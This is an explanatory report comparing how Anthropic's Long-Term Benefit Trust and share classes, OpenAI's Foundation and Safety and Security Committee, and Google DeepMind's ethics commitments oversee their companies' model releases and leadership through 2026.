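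According to the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston, the trust was due to gain a majority of Anthropic's board by September 2027. It did so early, in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Directors chosen by the trust then held four of the seven seats.

The directors chosen by the trust lost their majority within weeks. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by loops, a writer on the forum LessWrong, notes that one of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May and that his seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. By leaving the seat empty, the trustees gave the chief executive, whom the board supervises, the power to break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

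According to Anthropic's prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. If the trustees believed that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could advise the executives to wait. If the executives refused, the trustees could urge their four directors to vote for a delay, and four votes out of seven would normally be enough. If those directors also refused, the trustees could replace them with others who could stop the release or dismiss the chief executive, but the model might already be on sale by then.

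The trustees would also have to learn of the danger in time. They receive the staff's criticisms of Anthropic's Risk Reports only after the chief executive's decision. According to loops, Anthropic must also give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a majority of its shares or a sufficiently capable model.

Few people can act if the trustees neglect their purpose. Under the original trust agreement, the company could enforce the trust, and so could groups of shareholders who had held enough of its shares for long enough. The agreement did not give employees or the public that right.

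### What changed when Anthropic went public

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
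| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can choose all three if they agree. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes.

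The founders can keep this control even after giving away most of their wealth. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83, and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the votes of their special share are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The special share expires once their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, and the trust would then be the most powerful body in the company.

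For now, Anthropic's founders may be able to overrule the trust. When Anthropic set it up, the company called it experimental and let sufficiently large majorities of shareholders change it without the trustees' consent. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. After reading the preliminary prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule it once the company was public. If he is right, the trust is well protected against Amazon and Google but less so against the executives its directors supervise.

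In OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, employees threatened to leave. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, the founders might instead be able to ask employees to vote with them against the trust. That would be less dangerous for the company than a mass walkout and would give staff a formal part in the dispute. It would also make it easier for a popular chief executive to defeat the directors, even if they were right. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that holders lose their Class E shares if they join a rival, so employees who had already left for a competitor could not take part.

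The share classes protect the directors from being outvoted, but the company still has to meet large financial commitments. Zinner puts Anthropic's long-term commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year after 30 September 2026. Some of its financing is also conditional, including Google's, which depends partly on revenue targets that Anthropic redacted in the published contracts. Delaying a profitable model could therefore make it harder for Anthropic to meet its commitments or obtain financing, as well as lower its share price. Anthropic has some room to wait, since it expected to net about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale of shares. Zinner cautions that the suppliers' contractual rights do not show that any of them has put pressure on the company.

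The share offering made the trust easier to examine. In early October, loops complained that the trust agreement was secret, and later that month Anthropic published it with the prospectus. The trust also contributes a closing commentary to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), and the company plans to issue such a report every year. The commentary lets the trustees express disagreement publicly without removing a director.

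### OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025

OpenAI's nonprofit already controlled the whole organisation, so the dispute was over how much control it would give up. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit own part of a new public benefit corporation without controlling it. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that former OpenAI employee Page Hedley helped to organise, urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in. In May 2025 OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, later acknowledged that the company had changed its plan in discussions with the two states.

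The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a "statement of no objection", and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court. In return, OpenAI committed itself to the Foundation's sole power over the company's directors, and to the rule that they consider only the mission on safety and security questions. It also accepted these conditions:

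- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or stop a release.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board.
- The Foundation keeps access to the company's models, research and employees.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before restricting the Foundation's rights of control, and advance notice of other significant changes in governance.

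JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* summarises the appointment power, and Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains the rule on separate directors. The Foundation exercises its power through Class N shares, which carry the decisive vote at OpenAI, unlike Anthropic's shares of the same name. The agreement published by the California Department of Justice (2025) also protects these shares against charter changes that would single them out for harm.

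The attorneys general can enforce these rules from outside the company, whereas Anthropic's trust has no outside enforcer. They meet the Foundation's board twice a year and senior staff four times a year. They made their consent depend on the conditions and reserved the right to go to court, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. But they could also agree to relax the conditions. One expert told Fortune in June 2026 that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised if the company asked them to do so.

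In OpenAI's restructuring, the Foundation also gave up its claim to any profit beyond a cap on investors' returns, because the cap was removed. The company's earlier rules put the mission ahead of profit in all its work, but the mission now has absolute priority only on safety and security.

The stricter rule therefore applies only if the directors classify a decision as a safety question. A model that could help someone make a weapon clearly raises one. The company could see advertising in ChatGPT, which prompted Zoë Hitzig to resign, as an ordinary business decision, while a critic could see it as a serious danger to users' minds.

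### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up this committee in May 2024, with Altman as one of its members. He left that September, when Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. Under the 2025 agreement, Kolter attends the company's board meetings and receives all the safety and security information that its directors do.

This makes it harder for executives to withhold information from the committee. Being denied information was a large part of the former directors' complaint about Altman. But it helps little if executives mislead the whole board, because Kolter would receive the same misleading account.

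The committee can stop a release, which is a more direct power than any Anthropic's trust has. Hedley, though a critic of the restructuring, called this power and the mission-only rule "silver linings". Kolter testified that the committee twice asked for a delay and met no pushback, which is good evidence that it has some influence. But he described requests that the company accepted, so the committee's power to overrule a determined chief executive remains untested. Public accounts of the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra mention the company's safety tests but do not make the committee's role clear.

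In September 2026 Kolter was still the only Foundation director outside the company's board, and OpenAI had until 28 October to have a second. The committee's other members therefore sat on both boards, as did nearly everyone who could vote to dismiss the company's directors. Dismissing directors was the Foundation's most important power, but these people would have had to remove themselves to dismiss the whole company board.

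Directors who serve on both boards also owe duties to two organisations whose interests can differ. The Foundation might want to delay a product that the company needs for revenue, or to sell shares at a bad time for the company. But shared directors know the business well, and the board that dismissed Altman suffered from knowing too little. A larger group of separate directors, with the same access to meetings and documents as Kolter, would have most of that knowledge without the divided duties. Two such directors could object but not outvote the rest.

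Weissman, a critic of the plan, told The Philadelphia Inquirer in October 2025 that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. He overlooks that the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but the board lost the struggle that followed, and his criticism fits the period since then better. The committee's two requests are the clearest sign that the nonprofit has restrained the company.

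Taylor answered in OpenAI's announcement of the restructuring that the nonprofit remained in control and now had a direct path to major resources. At OpenAI's May 2026 valuation, a 26% stake was worth more than $220 billion. That money could pay for a lot of charitable work, but it does not resolve the complaint about control. The stake may even make the problem worse, because the Foundation loses money whenever the company's value falls.

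### Google DeepMind's promises

When Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders sought to protect its mission through the terms of the sale. Google agreed to set up an ethics board. Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, said the following year that the terms also ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology. The Economist's magazine 1843 reported in 2019 that a confidential agreement gave the ethics board control over any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind created. Google never published the board's membership, and outsiders did not know what it decided, so they could not tell whether it restrained anyone.

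DeepMind accepted more open scrutiny of its health work. In 2016 it appointed a panel of unpaid independent reviewers, who were free to criticise it in public and published two annual reports. The panel ended after a reorganisation by DeepMind's parent company, announced in late 2018, in which Google would take over the health business.

The founders also tried to change DeepMind's legal form. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. One of their ideas was a nonprofit-style structure, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The talks ended that spring without an agreement. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and DeepMind's research became more closely tied to Google's products.

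In May 2024 nearly 200 staff signed a letter calling on the laboratory's leaders to end military use of its technology and create a new governance body to prevent it in future. Google told Time magazine that it followed its AI principles. It also said that the Israeli government contract that worried many of the signatories was not directed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence.

In February 2025 Google dropped the promise in those principles not to develop AI for weapons. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, defended the new principles by arguing that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security.

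Google signed a deal in April 2026 that lets the Pentagon use its technology. Several employees said publicly that they had resigned over it, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Alex Turner, a researcher who campaigned against the deal before leaving, wrote in Transformer that he had wanted to prevent a deal with no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He described Google DeepMind as "an experiment in responsible corporate governance" that had finally failed.

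Google's 2025 argument is a serious case for working with the military, and many people in democratic countries would agree with it. But someone could accept it and still want firm limits in the contract. The argument also does not address Turner's point about governance. The sale terms depended on people inside Google insisting on them, and by 2025 Hassabis, who had helped obtain them, was publicly defending national security work.

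Turner may have dated the failure too late. DeepMind had no independent board when Google signed the Pentagon deal, and its best chance of getting one had passed in 2021. Until 2026, there was still hope that its leaders would refuse such work even without a structure that allowed them to.

In August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis would step down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet. Axios linked the wider upheaval to delayed models and departing researchers as well as to the protests. The chairmanship does not by itself make the laboratory more independent of its parent company.

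### Which powers anyone has used

The table compares the three structures at the end of 2026. "No known use" means there is no public record of anyone using the power.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints directors or leaders | The trust elects four of seven directors (**used**); the founders can decide the other three | The Foundation appoints all the company's directors (**used**) | Google and Alphabet (**used**) |
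| Who can remove them | The trust, for its four directors (no known use) | The Foundation (no known use since the restructuring) | Google and Alphabet (no known use over safety) |
| Who can stop a release | The chief executive (**used**) or the board; the trust only through its directors (no known use) | Executives (**used**) or the safety committee (requested two delays; no known order to stop) | Google's executives; no independent overseer |
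| What overseers learn | Risk Reports, staff criticisms and notice of certain actions | The committee's chair receives the directors' safety information | No independent overseer |
| Who can change the rules | The founders and employees together, in Mowshowitz's reading (no known use) | OpenAI, but the attorneys general can object (no known use) | Google (**used** in 2025 to drop its promise on weapons) |

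Google DeepMind's parent company has used its powers freely, and the laboratory's founders never obtained strong powers of their own. The other two organisations' records are harder to interpret, because overseers can leave a power unused for very different reasons.

Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's committee may not have needed to go further because they agree with the executives. Anthropic's president welcomed the director whom the trust appointed in April, and OpenAI accepted the delays its committee asked for. A committee's power to stop a release may also lead executives to drop a bad plan before presenting it.

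Overseers may also hold back because they expect to lose. Three of the four OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman lost their own seats within a week. Before removing a director, Anthropic's trustees would have to consider whether the founders and employees would unite against them.

In other cases, the overseers may not know that anything is wrong. Two employees reportedly warned OpenAI executives before the Hugging Face break-in, but the company's safety committee could have acted on the warning only if somebody had passed it on. The published accounts do not make clear whether anyone did.
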